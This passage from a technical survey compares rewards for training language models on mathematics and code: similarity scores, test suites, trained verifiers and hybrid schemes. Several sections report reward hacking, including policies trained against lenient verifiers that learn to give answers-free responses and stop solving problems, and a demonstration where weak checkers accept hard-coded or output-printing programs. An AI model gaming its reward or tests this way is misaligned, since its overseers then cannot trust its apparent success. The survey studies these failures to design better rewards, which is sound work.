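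The correct-answer term is the main protection. With λ no greater than 1, a wrong answer can never receive a higher reward than a right one, however closely it follows the teacher. The loss at λ = 1.0 must therefore have another cause. If every answer in a group is wrong, the reward is λ · F1, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels λ. λ also cancels if every answer is right, so it matters only in groups with both right and wrong answers.

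Suppose such a group has two right and two wrong responses, and each pair has one response with an F1 of 0.8 and one with an F1 of 0.2. The right response with an F1 of 0.2 presumably took a valid route that the teacher didn't. Its advantage is +1 when λ = 0, +0.67 when λ = 0.5 and only +0.34 when λ = 1.0, where the other right response gets +1.37. Raising λ therefore puts more weight on solving the problem in the teacher's way and less on being right. Li, Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their method can give too little credit to valid alternatives.

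The second protection is exact matching of symbols, so a near miss such as "x = −3" for "x = 3" gets no credit. But the equivalent equation "2x = 6" gets no credit either. When Li, Ji and colleagues aligned all the words and symbols in the reasoning instead of only the formulas, accuracy on MATH was 28.4%, no better than with the correct-answer reward alone.

These two systems show that resemblance to a reference solution can be a useful signal in mathematics, provided that the comparison covers one short step or a separate check decides whether the answer is right. But neither used a cross-encoder or gave credit for similar meaning, so they don't show that an off-the-shelf cross-encoder would provide that signal. The one that Xu, Chen and colleagues tried in mathematics brought no clear improvement.

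### Final answers, steps and proofs

A similarity score adds little when grading final answers. A symbolic checker takes little compute and is nearly always right when it accepts a number or a simple expression. It has trouble with matrices and piecewise functions, but a similarity score faces the same double mismatch there, and a strong language model that compares the answer with the reference is a better substitute.

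Scoring the steps of a solution is a more promising use, because a right answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, examined solutions from a 4-billion-parameter model trained with rewards for correct final answers. Human annotators identified six ways in which the model reached correct answers through faulty reasoning. For instance, it divided by x without checking that x was not 0, or tested a rule on a few cases and declared it true for all. In a "miracle step", it stated the correct result without deriving it, after a confused or failed attempt.

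Miracle steps may partly come from memory. When Mang and colleagues had the model answer without any reasoning, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely guesses for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of those with other faults.

Comparing steps with a reference could catch some of these faults. A solution with a miracle step leaves out much of the derivation, so its recall should be low. Faulty steps that look right are harder to detect. One of the paper's examples simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two sixes. A reference that divides both numbers by 16 contains the same line, "16/64 = 1/4", so a scorer that compares only the formulas would give the faulty step full credit.

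The same symbol can also mean different things. Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning*, point out that "p" may stand for a prime number in one problem and a probability in another. They use similarity to find examples for a model that judges steps, and they look for similar questions first so that the example steps come from comparable problems. Comparing a response only with a reference for the same problem removes most of this ambiguity, but not all. If x is a rectangle's width in the reference and its length in the response, the same equation has a different meaning in each.

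Full proofs are the worst case for a similarity score because a proof is valid only if every step is valid, while F1 behaves like an average over the steps. Suppose a reference proof has 20 steps. A response that copies 19 of them and replaces the remaining one with a false claim gets an F1 of at least 0.95. A valid 20-step proof by another method might share only the opening assumption and the conclusion, and would get 0.10.

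Proof assistants such as Lean check every inference mechanically, so they can accept a proof that looks nothing like the reference. But the theorem and proof must be written in Lean's formal language. Gupta and Joshi note that Lean certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement expresses the intended problem. One audit of five formal-proof benchmarks reported 4,833 findings, including statements that were trivially true or impossible to prove.

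Small changes also matter when comparing the formal statement with the original problem, a task that might seem suited to a similarity score. For example, "For every integer x there is an integer y such that y > x" is true, but "There is an integer y such that for every integer x, y > x" is false, although it uses the same words.

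## Code: similar programs that behave differently

As in mathematics, one changed symbol can make code wrong, and two programs can do the same job with hardly any text in common. But one can run a program and judge it by what it returns instead of by its text, which isn't possible with a written derivation.

### Equivalence and tests

*LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (2025) defines two programs as equivalent if they give the same output for every possible input. No algorithm can decide this for every pair of programs. If one could, it could also decide whether any given program P that needs no input eventually stops, by comparing a program that returns 0 with one that runs P and then returns 0. These two programs are equivalent exactly when P stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide whether a program stops in every case.

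Many pairs are still easy to settle, and in practice programmers rely on tests. A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. A test suite covers only a finite number of inputs, so a program that passes may still be wrong on others.

The function below counts how many prices are under a limit.

```python
def count_below(prices, limit):
    n = 0
    for p in prices:
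        if p < limit:
            n += 1
    return n
```

With this function as the reference, the policy could write three other versions. A near-copy has `p <= limit` instead of `p < limit`, so it also counts prices equal to the limit. A rewrite replaces the whole body with `return sum(p < limit for p in prices)`, which always gives the same count as the reference. A stub returns 0. The table gives each version's output on three tests and its string score, 2M/T, applied here to whole names, numbers and symbols.

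| Version | String score | Prices 3, 5, 8 and limit 6 (expected: 2) | Prices 3, 5, 8 and limit 5 (expected: 1) | No prices, limit 5 (expected: 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copy | 0.96 | 2 | 2 (wrong) | 0 |
| Rewrite | 0.53 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Stub | 0.50 | 0 (wrong) | 0 (wrong) | 0 |

If these three responses formed a GRPO group, the string scores would give the near-copy an advantage of +1.41, the rewrite −0.63 and the stub −0.78. Training would reinforce the bug and discourage the only correct program almost as strongly as it discourages the stub. Only the rewrite passes the tests, but without the middle test the near-copy would pass too.

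### Do similarity scores track working code?

A scorer that has learned from code might do better than one that counts shared symbols. *CodeBERTScore* (2023) adapted BERTScore by taking its token vectors from a model pretrained on code. On average across four programming languages, the metric's scores correlated better with functional correctness (whether a program passes its tests) than those of BLEU and the other metrics tested.

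CodeBERTScore outperformed the other metrics in its group, but it can still be a poor guide to whether code works. *On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness* (Naik, 2024) examines solutions by ten language models to two sets of short Python problems. CodeBERTScore's correlation with passing the tests was only 0.16, which accounts for less than 3% of the variation in whether solutions passed. Edit similarity, which is based on the number of characters that must change to turn the response into the reference, did slightly better at 0.19. CodeBERTScore's rank correlation with edit similarity was 0.89, so it seems to measure mostly how much editing a response needs to match the reference.

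A model that solves far fewer problems than another can still have a higher average CodeBERTScore. On one of the problem sets, CodeLLaMA-13B solved 1.8% of problems and averaged 0.705, while StarChat2-15B solved 36.6% and averaged 0.500. Naik also replaced the variable names in the responses with generic ones, which can't change what a program does, and the average score fell from 0.879 to 0.847. GRPO could magnify this small drop.

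Naik's correlations pool many problems, so they don't show how well a scorer ranks several attempts at the same problem. *ExecRetrieval* (Kapoor and Khan, 2026) comes closer to testing this. Its benchmark has 939 Python tasks, each with a correct program and, for all but one task, four buggy versions that differ from it by a single edit. For each task, embedding models ranked all 4,694 programs by similarity to a plain-language description of the task.

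The best model, Gemini Embedding 2, always ranked a correct program in its top ten results, but it ranked one first for only 33.1% of tasks, compared with 20% for a random pick from the five versions. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, at least one buggy version outscored the correct program for 78.4% of tasks, compared with 80% for a random order. That model could find the right group of programs but was barely better than chance at picking the working one. Wrong comparison operators, the fault in the near-copy of `count_below`, were the hardest to detect. Programs with this fault outscored the correct one 48.0% of the time, compared with 44.3% for all edits.

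These models were bi-encoders comparing a description with code, but the difficulty remains when code is compared with code. In *Residual Risk Assessment in Benign Code* (2026), code models' embeddings of functions with a security flaw and their repaired versions typically had cosine similarities of 0.97 to 0.99. A response that left the flaw in place would therefore score very highly against the repaired function, and a valid repair in a different style could easily score lower.

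Working programs can also differ greatly from the reference. In *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting* (2026), AI agents rewrote six software projects from scratch, 54 times in all. Of these rewrites, 46 passed the tests of the project's behaviour, but the median text similarity to the original was 12.6%. Similarity also varied greatly between repeated runs of the same agent on the same project, with a standard deviation of 13.2 points. A reward based on similarity would have favoured some working rewrites over others largely by chance.

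One could instead ask a language model whether two programs are equivalent. In *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (2026), models were right about 72–75% of the time when both programs were correct, but only 46–48% of the time when one failed its tests. A checker with these error rates would have a J of about 0.2. These figures are averages over models that behaved quite differently. Two of the stronger ones, o4-mini and GPT-OSS-20B, were better at spotting differences than at recognising equivalence. Both models are old by now, and newer ones are probably more accurate.

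### Rewarding patches without running them

A similarity reward has nevertheless helped in software repair, where a model receives a bug report and some source files and writes a patch (a set of edits). Testing a patch requires setting up the whole project in an isolated container. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in *Nemotron-Cascade* that the difficulty of managing many containers had limited earlier training sets to about 10,000 examples. They avoided this difficulty by comparing each patch with the one a human developer had written. Wei and colleagues had already trained Llama 3 models this way on a large scale, using the public history of open-source projects and rewarding text similarity to the real solution.

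The reward in *Nemotron-Cascade* has four cases:

- 1 if the patch is identical to the developer's
- 0 if it leaves the code unchanged
- −1 if the program that reads patches can't parse it
- otherwise, a similarity score between 0 and 1

For the last case, Wang and colleagues compared two scorers. The lexical scorer measures shared text, as Wei and colleagues' did. The semantic scorer's output is the probability that a language model, Kimi-Dev-72B, assigns to "yes" when asked whether the two patches are similar in meaning. Wang and colleagues also tried both scorers with a threshold that sets any reward below 0.5 to 0.

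They trained a 14-billion-parameter model with each version and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and feature requests with tests to check whether a patch works. The model received either the files that needed changing or four files selected by an automatic search. The table shows the average success rate over four attempts and the share of problems solved at least once.

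| Reward | Correct files, average | Correct files, at least once | Search results, average | Search results, at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 41.7% | 55.8% | 38.8% | 54.4% |
| Lexical | 42.6% | 57.0% | 41.2% | 54.0% |
| Lexical with threshold | 42.8% | 58.0% | 41.6% | 55.2% |
| Semantic | 43.0% | 58.6% | 42.3% | 56.4% |
| Semantic with threshold | 42.9% | 57.0% | 42.1% | 56.8% |

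Without the threshold, the semantic reward beat the lexical one in every column, by 0.4 to 2.4 points. The threshold improved all four lexical results but lowered three of the four semantic ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that lexical scores below 0.5 are unreliable, while low semantic scores are still informative. This makes sense because a patch that shares little text with the developer's may be a valid alternative or nonsense, and distinguishing the two requires understanding the code.

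However, the differences are small. A 0.4-point gap in the average is eight attempts out of 2,000. Each average comes from four runs that repeated the sampling but not the training. The improvement over the starting model is clearer, especially with search results, where the semantic reward added 3.5 points.

Kimi-Dev-72B is also very different from the cross-encoders people normally download. It is a coding model with 72 billion parameters, about five times as many as the policy and 120 times as many as the reranker Labre used for mathematical definitions. Like a generative reranker, it reads both patches together and produces one score, but its extensive training in code can help it work out what each patch does. The experiment supports using a strong code model to compare patches, but gives no reason to expect similar results from a small model trained on search results or sentence pairs.

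Even this team used tests where it could. For competitive programming, the reward was 1 if a program passed every test and 0 otherwise. Tests also helped after the repair model was finished. The model solved 43.1% of the SWE-bench problems with one patch each, and 53.8% when it wrote 32 patches per problem and the system chose among them mainly by running tests.

### An embedding reward for Prolog programs

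*Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool* uses a much smaller scorer. A 3-billion-parameter model learned to solve school mathematics problems by writing programs in Prolog, a language in which programs consist of facts and rules. The basic reward came from running the program and comparing its result with the right answer, with further points for syntax and format. A second version added similarity to a reference program, calculated as the average of the cosine similarity between the two programs' MiniLM sentence embeddings and the share of the reference's predicate names (the names of its facts and rules) that also occurred in the response. A third version added rewards for program structure, a penalty for writing the answer directly into the program, and weights that changed during training.

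The table shows accuracy on 375 problems for four prompts. With several tries, the model could write up to 20 programs and stopped at the first one that returned a number, even if the number was wrong.

| Prompt | Basic, one try | With similarity, one try | Third version, one try | Basic, several tries | With similarity, several tries | Third version, several tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
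| Minimal | 77.9% | 80.3% | 82.7% | 85.3% | 84.5% | 82.9% |
| Fixed layout | 85.3% | 73.6% | 64.3% | 89.9% | 84.5% | 83.7% |
| Every number as a named fact | 34.4% | 33.1% | 26.3% | 66.9% | 73.6% | 62.4% |
| Review before answering | 74.4% | 79.7% | 72.0% | 88.5% | 88.3% | 87.7% |

The basic reward produced the highest accuracy overall, 89.9%, and came first in five of the eight comparisons. Adding similarity changed accuracy by between −11.7 and +6.7 points. On average, it lowered accuracy by 1.3 points with one try and made almost no difference with several. The results show no sign of a general benefit, and the effect seems to depend on the prompt.

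With the fixed-layout prompt and one try, the study's own measure of similarity to the reference programs rose from 5.6% to 29.1%, while accuracy fell from 85.3% to 73.6%. The policy had learned to produce the similarity that the extra reward encouraged, but this did not improve accuracy and may have reduced it.

The scale of the rewards makes this unsurprising. A right answer earned 2 points and a wrong number earned 1, while similarity added between 0.5 and 2. A program that copied the reference except for one wrong symbol could therefore earn almost 3 points from these two parts, while a correct program with different names and a different structure might earn only 2.5.

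But the similarity reward was also meant to get the model to put its reasoning into the program, where people could check it. With the basic reward alone, the model mostly reasoned in English and then wrote a program that did little more than state the result, such as `C = 10`. Running that program confirms the number but not the reasoning. Under the fixed-layout prompt with several tries, only 1.6% of programs had the intended structure with the basic reward. Adding similarity raised this to just 3.2%, while the third version, which rewarded structure directly, raised it to 89.6%.

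### Tests make mistakes too

The near-copy of `count_below` passes if nobody tests a price equal to the limit, and real test suites have many such gaps. In a small demonstration, Ray (2026, *Before the Model Learns the Bug*) tried a deliberately weak checker on four correct programs and 16 wrong ones. The checker ran only the tests visible to the programmer, and it also accepted a program that merely printed the expected text. It accepted all 16 wrong programs, including some with the visible answers hard-coded. A stricter checker with hidden tests rejected all 16 and still accepted the four correct ones. Since the wrong programs were built to exploit these weaknesses, the result shows that such failures are possible but doesn't measure how often they happen.

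Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured how gaps in an existing test suite affect training. MBPP, a popular set of short Python problems, has about three tests per problem, and an extended version adds about 105 more. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model with GRPO on 250 of these problems, using either the original tests or only the extra ones as the reward. Zhang ran each setup five times for 400 steps and preregistered the main analyses.

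The policy with the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward during training. On new problems, where both policies were graded with the extra tests, it scored 0.20 points lower, and the data make a gap of more than 0.75 points unlikely. The additional reward therefore reflected no additional ability, but rewarding wrong programs did no measurable harm. Both policies improved by two to three points on new MBPP problems.

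These results look different from those of the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, in which systematic false positives led to plateaus and collapse. The errors in Zhang's study were systematic too, since a weak test accepts the same wrong program every time. But in the arithmetic task, one habit, such as writing "python", earned the reward on every question. A gap in MBPP's tests usually affects only one problem, so the policy probably has much less to generalise from. Zhang found that untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong programs, and that these programs' share of the rewards did not grow during training. Larger models, or models trained for longer, might still learn more general tricks, such as recognising which inputs the tests use.

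The gaps were also easy to find before training. Zhang had the untrained model write 16 programs per problem and checked which passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. This flagged 77 of the 250 problems. During training, 45.9% of the rewarded programs for these problems failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% for the other problems.

More tests don't guarantee a correct verdict, however. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that earned a reward from the original tests but failed the extra ones, and could confirm that 47.57% were wrong. Many of the others failed because an extra test was faulty, used an input the problem didn't allow, expected a different convention or hit a time limit. A larger suite can therefore give correct programs too little reward, as a strict symbolic checker does in mathematics.

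Such mistakes can at least be fixed one at a time. Anyone who notices the bug in the near-copy can add a test with a price equal to the limit, and the suite will then reject every program with that bug, however it is written. With a similarity reward, adding the one-line rewrite as a second reference would give that rewrite full marks, but the near-copy would still score 0.96, and another correct rewrite could score lower.

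### When similarity is a reasonable substitute

*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, recommends running the code as the main reward for program repair when patches can be tested. For repairing security flaws, it recommends similarity when execution gives no usable signal. Some old projects no longer build, and some code needs special hardware or a private database. Without a similarity reward, it may be impossible to train on these examples at all, so even an imperfect score can be worth using. But flawed and repaired functions have near-identical embeddings, which suggests that relying on similarity is particularly risky in security.

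The scorer also needs training on code. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) found that general text-embedding models were worse than encoders pretrained on code at recognising small edits that leave a program's behaviour unchanged. Pretraining on code isn't enough by itself, as the results for flawed and repaired functions show. Search performance isn't a reliable guide either, since *Lost in the Latent Space* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 14 embedding models, found that models with similar search performance could react very differently to the same harmless change. Before using a scorer as a reward, it therefore makes sense to test it on pairs of programs whose behaviour is known.

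Finally, the task should have one natural solution. There are only a few sensible ways to add a missing check for an empty list, and most of them resemble the developer's patch. This may partly explain why even lexical similarity helped in *Nemotron-Cascade*. A whole program can be written in many more ways, and as the rewritten projects show, a working version may share almost no text with the original. For such tasks, the score would mainly measure how closely the policy imitates one author.

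A similarity reward is hard to justify for a function like `count_below`, which runs in a fraction of a second and needs only a handful of tests, or for most other programming exercises. Where similarity is the only practical reward, some tasks with tests are still necessary to measure progress, because the similarity score can rise while accuracy falls, as it did with the fixed-layout Prolog prompt.

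## Domain-trained matchers, verifiers and combinations

A designer who wants a graded reward for mathematics or code can retrain a published scorer on examples from the domain, restrict it to prose, replace it with a model trained to judge correctness, or let an exact check override its score. These options are listed roughly in order of how far they depart from an off-the-shelf score.

### Retraining on hard negatives

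The smallest change is to train the same cross-encoder on new data. Weller and colleagues suspect that rerankers trained on MS MARCO handle negation badly partly because that collection contains little of it. NevIR includes 948 training pairs in addition to its test pairs. Further training on such pairs raised scores on NevIR, but they remained far below human performance, and search results on MS MARCO became slightly worse. The loss in search quality hardly matters for a reward, but the remaining gap is a problem because negation is only one of the distinctions that a matcher for mathematics or code would have to learn.

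In both domains, a program can make the pairs and check many of the labels. The table uses a short formula and one line of `count_below`, the function that counts prices under a limit.

| Reference | Altered version | Label | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x − 5 | 3x + 5 | different | the difference simplifies to −10 |
| 3x − 5 | −5 + 3x | equal | the difference simplifies to 0 |
| 3x − 5 | (6x − 10) / 2 | equal | the difference simplifies to 0 |
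| `p < limit` | `p <= limit` | different | the counts differ when a price equals the limit |
| `p < limit` | `limit > p` | equal | swapping the sides of a comparison keeps its meaning |

For code, one input on which the original and mutated programs give different outputs proves that they behave differently. Passing tests can't prove that two programs are equivalent, so the "equal" examples should come from edits that can't change behaviour, such as renaming a variable consistently.

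If every wrong example in the training set is a one-symbol edit and every right one is a long rewrite, the matcher can succeed in training by learning that near-copies are wrong. The set therefore also needs small edits that keep the answer correct, such as the swapped comparison, and large edits that make it wrong.

Written steps are harder to alter automatically. *StructReward* has a strong language model rewrite exactly one step in a correct solution from the current policy. A program keeps the pair only if a single step changed and the solution still parses. These pairs are used to train the policy itself to find errors, and leaving them out lowered a 4-billion-parameter model's average on four benchmarks from 64.4 to 63.0. The same method could supply a matcher with examples close to what it will score in training. But the program doesn't check that the changed step is wrong, so some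 labels would be false.

Artificial mistakes may also be easier to detect than real ones. Gupta and Joshi report that AceMath-7B-RM, a 7-billion-parameter model that scores solutions to mathematics problems, accepted only 2.0% of artificially corrupted responses. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model on real responses to difficult problems, where it accepted 18% to 46% of the wrong ones, depending on the cut-off. The two tests also differed in their problems and cut-offs, so the type of mistake may not explain the whole difference.

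Retraining a matcher doesn't change the compute needed for scoring, and programs can generate most of the training data. But a program that can tell that 3x − 5 equals (6x − 10) / 2 can grade that answer without the matcher. The retrained matcher is useful only if it generalises to text the program can't parse, such as a step that mixes words and formulas, where its labels are harder to check.

### Matching by type

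This objection suggests using exact rules for numbers and symbols and a soft score for prose. *STAR* (Ni, Pu and colleagues, 2026) does this for function calls, in which a language model outputs the name of a function and values for its arguments. Its reward requires numbers and true-or-false values to match the reference exactly, and gives text a ROUGE-L score, which is based on the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order. The similarity of two calls is the sum of the argument scores divided by the number of distinct argument names across the two calls.

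Suppose the reference call reserves three laptops with a charger at the branch "Leeds Central".

| Change in the response | Branch | Laptops | Charger | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Leeds Central Library" | 0.80 | 1 | 1 | 0.93 |
| "York Central" | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 30 laptops | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |

The exact rule gives no credit for 30 instead of 3, although they look alike. The wrong city still gets half credit because its data type is text. Names, file paths and identifiers need an exact rule as much as numbers do, so the designer has to classify values by how much a small change matters, not only by data type.

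Ni and colleagues trained a model with 600 million parameters, first to imitate a larger model and then with GRPO. On ACEBench, a test that requires a different output format from the training data, the model scored 39.0 after imitation. Training with a yes-or-no reward lowered this to 35.7, while the similarity reward raised it to 53.0. On BFCL, another test of function calling, the two rewards led to almost the same result, 51.05 and 51.70. The gain on ACEBench supports partial credit in general more than matching by type, because no run used a soft score for the numbers as well.

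*StructReward* is stricter. It compares the result of each step with the results in a reference solution, using a tolerance for numbers, a standard form for symbolic expressions, and normalised capitals and spacing for short text. Each comparison gives 0 or 1, even for text, and the explanation around the result has no effect on the score. The total reward is

R = 0.10 · format + 0.25 · correct + 0.75 · correct · S · (1 + 0.15 · consistent)

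where S is the share of the response's steps whose results match the reference, and "consistent" is 1 if the last step agrees with the reported answer. A wrong answer can earn at most 0.10. A right answer in the proper format earns 0.35 if no step matches and 1.21 if all of them do.

However, S measures precision, not recall. A correct response with four steps, three of which match, earns about 1.00. Removing the unmatched step would raise this to 1.21, and so would cutting the response to a single step with the final result. The reward therefore penalises padding but not missing reasoning, and it gives a valid alternative solution little credit beyond the 0.35.

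Combining this reward with several other kinds of training raised average accuracy on four image-reasoning benchmarks by 3.6 to 4.4 points for three sizes of Qwen model. Every reduced version in *StructReward*'s experiments still includes the step reward, so the experiments don't show how much of the gain comes from it. The step reward takes little compute because it needs no neural scorer, but it requires reference solutions with a labelled result for every step.

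### Trained verifiers

A trained verifier estimates whether a response is correct, given the reference, instead of how similar the two are. Su, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, give a 7-billion-parameter language model the question, the reference answer and the last line of the response, and tell it to output 1 for correct or 0 for wrong. The reward is

R = P(1) / (P(0) + P(1))

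The verifier's score has the same form as the Thai reranker's, but the verifier was trained differently. While a policy was being trained on 40,000 exam questions, four of its responses to each question were saved, and a 72-billion-parameter model accepted or rejected each response. The verifier learned to predict these 160,000 verdicts. A score of 0.8 therefore means roughly an 80% chance that the larger model would accept the response, which is much closer to a measure of correctness than a similarity rating is. Because the policy was still learning, its responses contain the kinds of mistakes and formatting faults that a reward has to handle.

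They used the verifier to train a new 7-billion-parameter policy on college exam questions from more than 48 subjects, without the answer options, and tested it on 6,000 other questions. The policy scored 15.0% before training and 23.1% after ordinary supervised training. The table shows its accuracy with five rewards and three training algorithms. REINFORCE and RLOO are alternatives to GRPO.

| Reward | REINFORCE | RLOO | GRPO |
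|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 24.2% | 26.3% | 22.6% |
| 72B model, yes or no | 26.6% | 28.4% | 25.5% |
| 72B model, soft | 30.3% | 30.6% | 27.0% |
| Trained 7B verifier, yes or no | 27.3% | 28.1% | 25.0% |
| Trained 7B verifier, soft | 31.2% | 30.0% | 30.3% |

The soft reward beat the yes-or-no reward in all six comparisons, by 1.5 to 5.3 points. Su, Yu and colleagues attribute this to richer feedback, but reduced randomness may also contribute. In their formula, the yes-or-no reward is a single verdict that equals 1 with probability R, where R is the soft reward, so both rewards have the same average. The soft reward removes the randomness of that single verdict, even if it contains no further information about the response.

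The 72-billion-parameter model used to train the verifier also graded the test answers. Its grades agreed closely with human grades on a sample of 500 answers, but the policy could still have learned to write answers that this grader scores highly. With RLOO, training with the verifier beat training with exact match by 3.7 points on the exam questions. The advantage was smaller on public benchmarks, where the averages were 50.6% against 49.6% in mathematics and 34.0% against 31.7% in general subjects. Either the gain transfers only partly, or some of it is specific to the grader.

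In an earlier version of the paper, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) also tried a similarity reward on school mathematics. The reference answers averaged between 34 and 54 words and often contained some of the reasoning. The reward was the share of distinct words that the response and the reference answer had in common (Jaccard similarity). After training, the policy's score fell from 43.4% to 41.7%. It reached 57.2% when the reward was instead a crude rule that accepted any response containing the reference answer, and 62.7% when the reward came from the 72-billion-parameter model's verdicts. This is the clearest case of a pure similarity reward failing in mathematics, though word overlap is a weaker scorer than a cross-encoder.

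Each verdict requires only one pass through the verifier. But a 7-billion-parameter model is more than 30 times the size of the 210-million-parameter encoder that Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues ran on a laptop, and it needs roughly 30 times as much compute per token.

### What trained verifiers get wrong

Language-model verifiers tend to accept too many wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi report one that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on a standard mathematics benchmark and rejected 16.2% of right ones, while a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones. That gives J = 0.50 for the model and 0.90 for the rule-based checker.

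Policies can also exploit these models. The models can approve responses that contain no answer, and in several experiments that Gupta and Joshi describe, policies found such responses on their own and stopped solving the problems. In one comparison, verifiers that output a score directly resisted simple tricks that fooled verifiers that generate a verdict as text. This supports keeping the cross-encoder's design and changing only its training, but the resulting model could still be exploited, as models trained to score reasoning steps have been.

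Not every trained model is too lenient. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues compared several checkers on 750 responses to 250 mathematics problems whose answers are hard to verify. The last column, J, is calculated from the other two.

| Checker | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule (math_reward) | 10.1% | 0.3% | 0.10 |
| math-verify, original library | 38.6% | 1.6% | 0.37 |
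| math-verify, version in a popular training library | 68.4% | 0.0% | 0.68 |
| general-verifier (trained verifier) | 49.5% | 6.3% | 0.43 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, cut-off 1 | 91.7% | 46.4% | 0.45 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, cut-off 7 | 62.4% | 18.1% | 0.44 |

The best symbolic checker beats both trained models here, and general-verifier misses half of the right answers. Raising AceMath-7B-RM's cut-off from 1 to 7 makes it accept fewer wrong answers but reject more right ones, leaving J almost unchanged. Its task is also harder because it scores a solution without the reference.

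*VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar division in a broader test. It collected 3,989 difficult questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology and had people label a reasoning model's response to each. Verifiers trained for the purpose were more accurate than general language models but missed more of the correct answers that differed in form from the reference. General models accepted more of these but were also more likely to accept wrong answers. The verifier xVerify-9B-C, which saw only the extracted final answer, was right 96.5% of the time in chemistry, 91.8% in physics and 89.2% in biology. Its overall accuracy of 89.1% implies about 79% in mathematics, since the four subjects have about 1,000 questions each.

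High accuracy on such a test doesn't ensure a good reward. In Aggarwal and colleagues' study, General-verifier's verdicts also matched human judgments on most of the disputed answers, yet the policy trained on those verdicts got worse.

### Consulting a model after a rule rejects

If a rule mostly errs by rejecting right answers, a designer can run it first and consult a model only about the responses it rejects. The small verifier TinyV has this role. Let the rule accept wrong answers at rate f and reject right ones at rate n, and let f′ and n′ be the model's rates for the responses it sees. A right answer now fails only if both reject it, and a wrong one passes if either accepts it, so

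false-negative rate = n · n′

false-positive rate = f + (1 − f) · f′

When the rule never accepts a wrong answer, f is 0 and the cascade improves J only if n(1 − n′) is greater than f′. The share of all right answers that the model accepts after the rule has rejected them must be larger than the share of wrong answers the model accepts.

Based on the figures above, the cascade can either lower or raise J. Combining the rule that rejected 10.4% of right answers with the language model that accepted 33.6% of wrong ones would lower J from 0.90 to 0.65. On the hard-to-verify problems, adding general-verifier to the better version of math-verify would raise J from 0.68 to 0.78. Both calculations assume that the model is as accurate on the responses the rule rejects as on all responses. This is probably optimistic, because the rejected responses are the ones with unusual formats.

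A strict rule leaves room for improvement. In an audit of 226,000 rejected responses that Gupta and Joshi cite, 38.5% were correct, mostly with differences in language, formatting or notation. Repairing these false negatives produced the gain of almost three points in final accuracy mentioned earlier. However, J can rise while training becomes less safe, because a policy can learn to trigger a model's false positives, while a rule's false negatives mostly delay learning. A low f′ therefore matters more than the formula implies.

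The rule saves little compute early in training, when the policy is usually wrong. Suppose the rule accepts 90% of right answers and no wrong ones. Then 91% of responses still go to the model when the policy is right 10% of the time, compared with 28% when it is right 80% of the time.

### Ranking within each verdict

A different combination lets the exact check separate right from wrong and uses the soft score only to rank responses with the same verdict. HERO, the method in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, first rescales each soft score within its verdict:

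u = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

The reward is then

R = −α + 2αu for rejected responses

R = 1 − β + 2βu for accepted responses

With α = β = 0.05, rejected responses receive rewards between −0.05 and 0.05 and accepted ones between 0.95 and 1.05, so no soft score can move a response from one range to the other.

The table applies this to the four pharmacy responses from the discussion of training, with the same reference, "The pharmacy closes at six in the evening." The exact check is right about all four in the fourth column, but in the fifth it fails to recognise "18:00" as six in the evening.

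| Response | Soft score | Advantage, soft score alone | Advantage, exact check right | Advantage, check rejects "18:00" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pharmacy shuts at six in the evening. | 0.98 | +0.73 | +1.09 | +1.72 |
| The pharmacy closes at nine in the evening. | 0.95 | +0.53 | −0.90 | −0.49 |
| The pharmacy closes at five in the evening. | 0.94 | +0.47 | −1.09 | −0.50 |
| You can collect your prescription until 18:00. | 0.60 | −1.72 | +0.90 | −0.74 |

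When the check is right, every advantage has the correct sign. Training still reinforces the reference's wording slightly more than the paraphrase, and penalizes "nine" slightly less than "five".

When the check rejects "18:00", the paraphrase gets the most negative advantage of the four responses. The check alone would give each rejected response −0.58, but the soft score ranks the paraphrase below the two wrong answers, which lowers its advantage further. Ranking within verdicts therefore stops the soft score from giving rejected answers as much credit as accepted ones, but it can't make up for the check rejecting a right answer. Even if the soft score had placed the paraphrase at the top of the rejected band, its reward would have been only 0.05.

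If the check rejected all four responses, perhaps because it couldn't find a time in any of the sentences, the advantages would be exactly those of the soft score alone, because every response would be in the same band and GRPO's division by the standard deviation would cancel the band's width. The policy therefore gets a signal from groups in which every response fails, which exact match can't provide, but nothing limits the soft score's influence in those groups.

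Tao, Kulikov and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on three sets of 2,000 mathematics problems, using AceMath-7B-RM for the soft score and math-verify for the exact check. Before training, the model averaged 48.2 on four benchmarks with easily checked answers and 47.1 on two whose answers need a language-model judge.

| Training problems | Test answers | Soft score alone | Exact check alone | HERO |
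|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to verify | Easy to verify | 56.4 | 58.3 | 62.0 |
| Easy to verify | Hard to verify | 54.6 | 57.1 | 66.3 |
| Hard to verify | Easy to verify | 55.1 | 47.4 | 56.8 |
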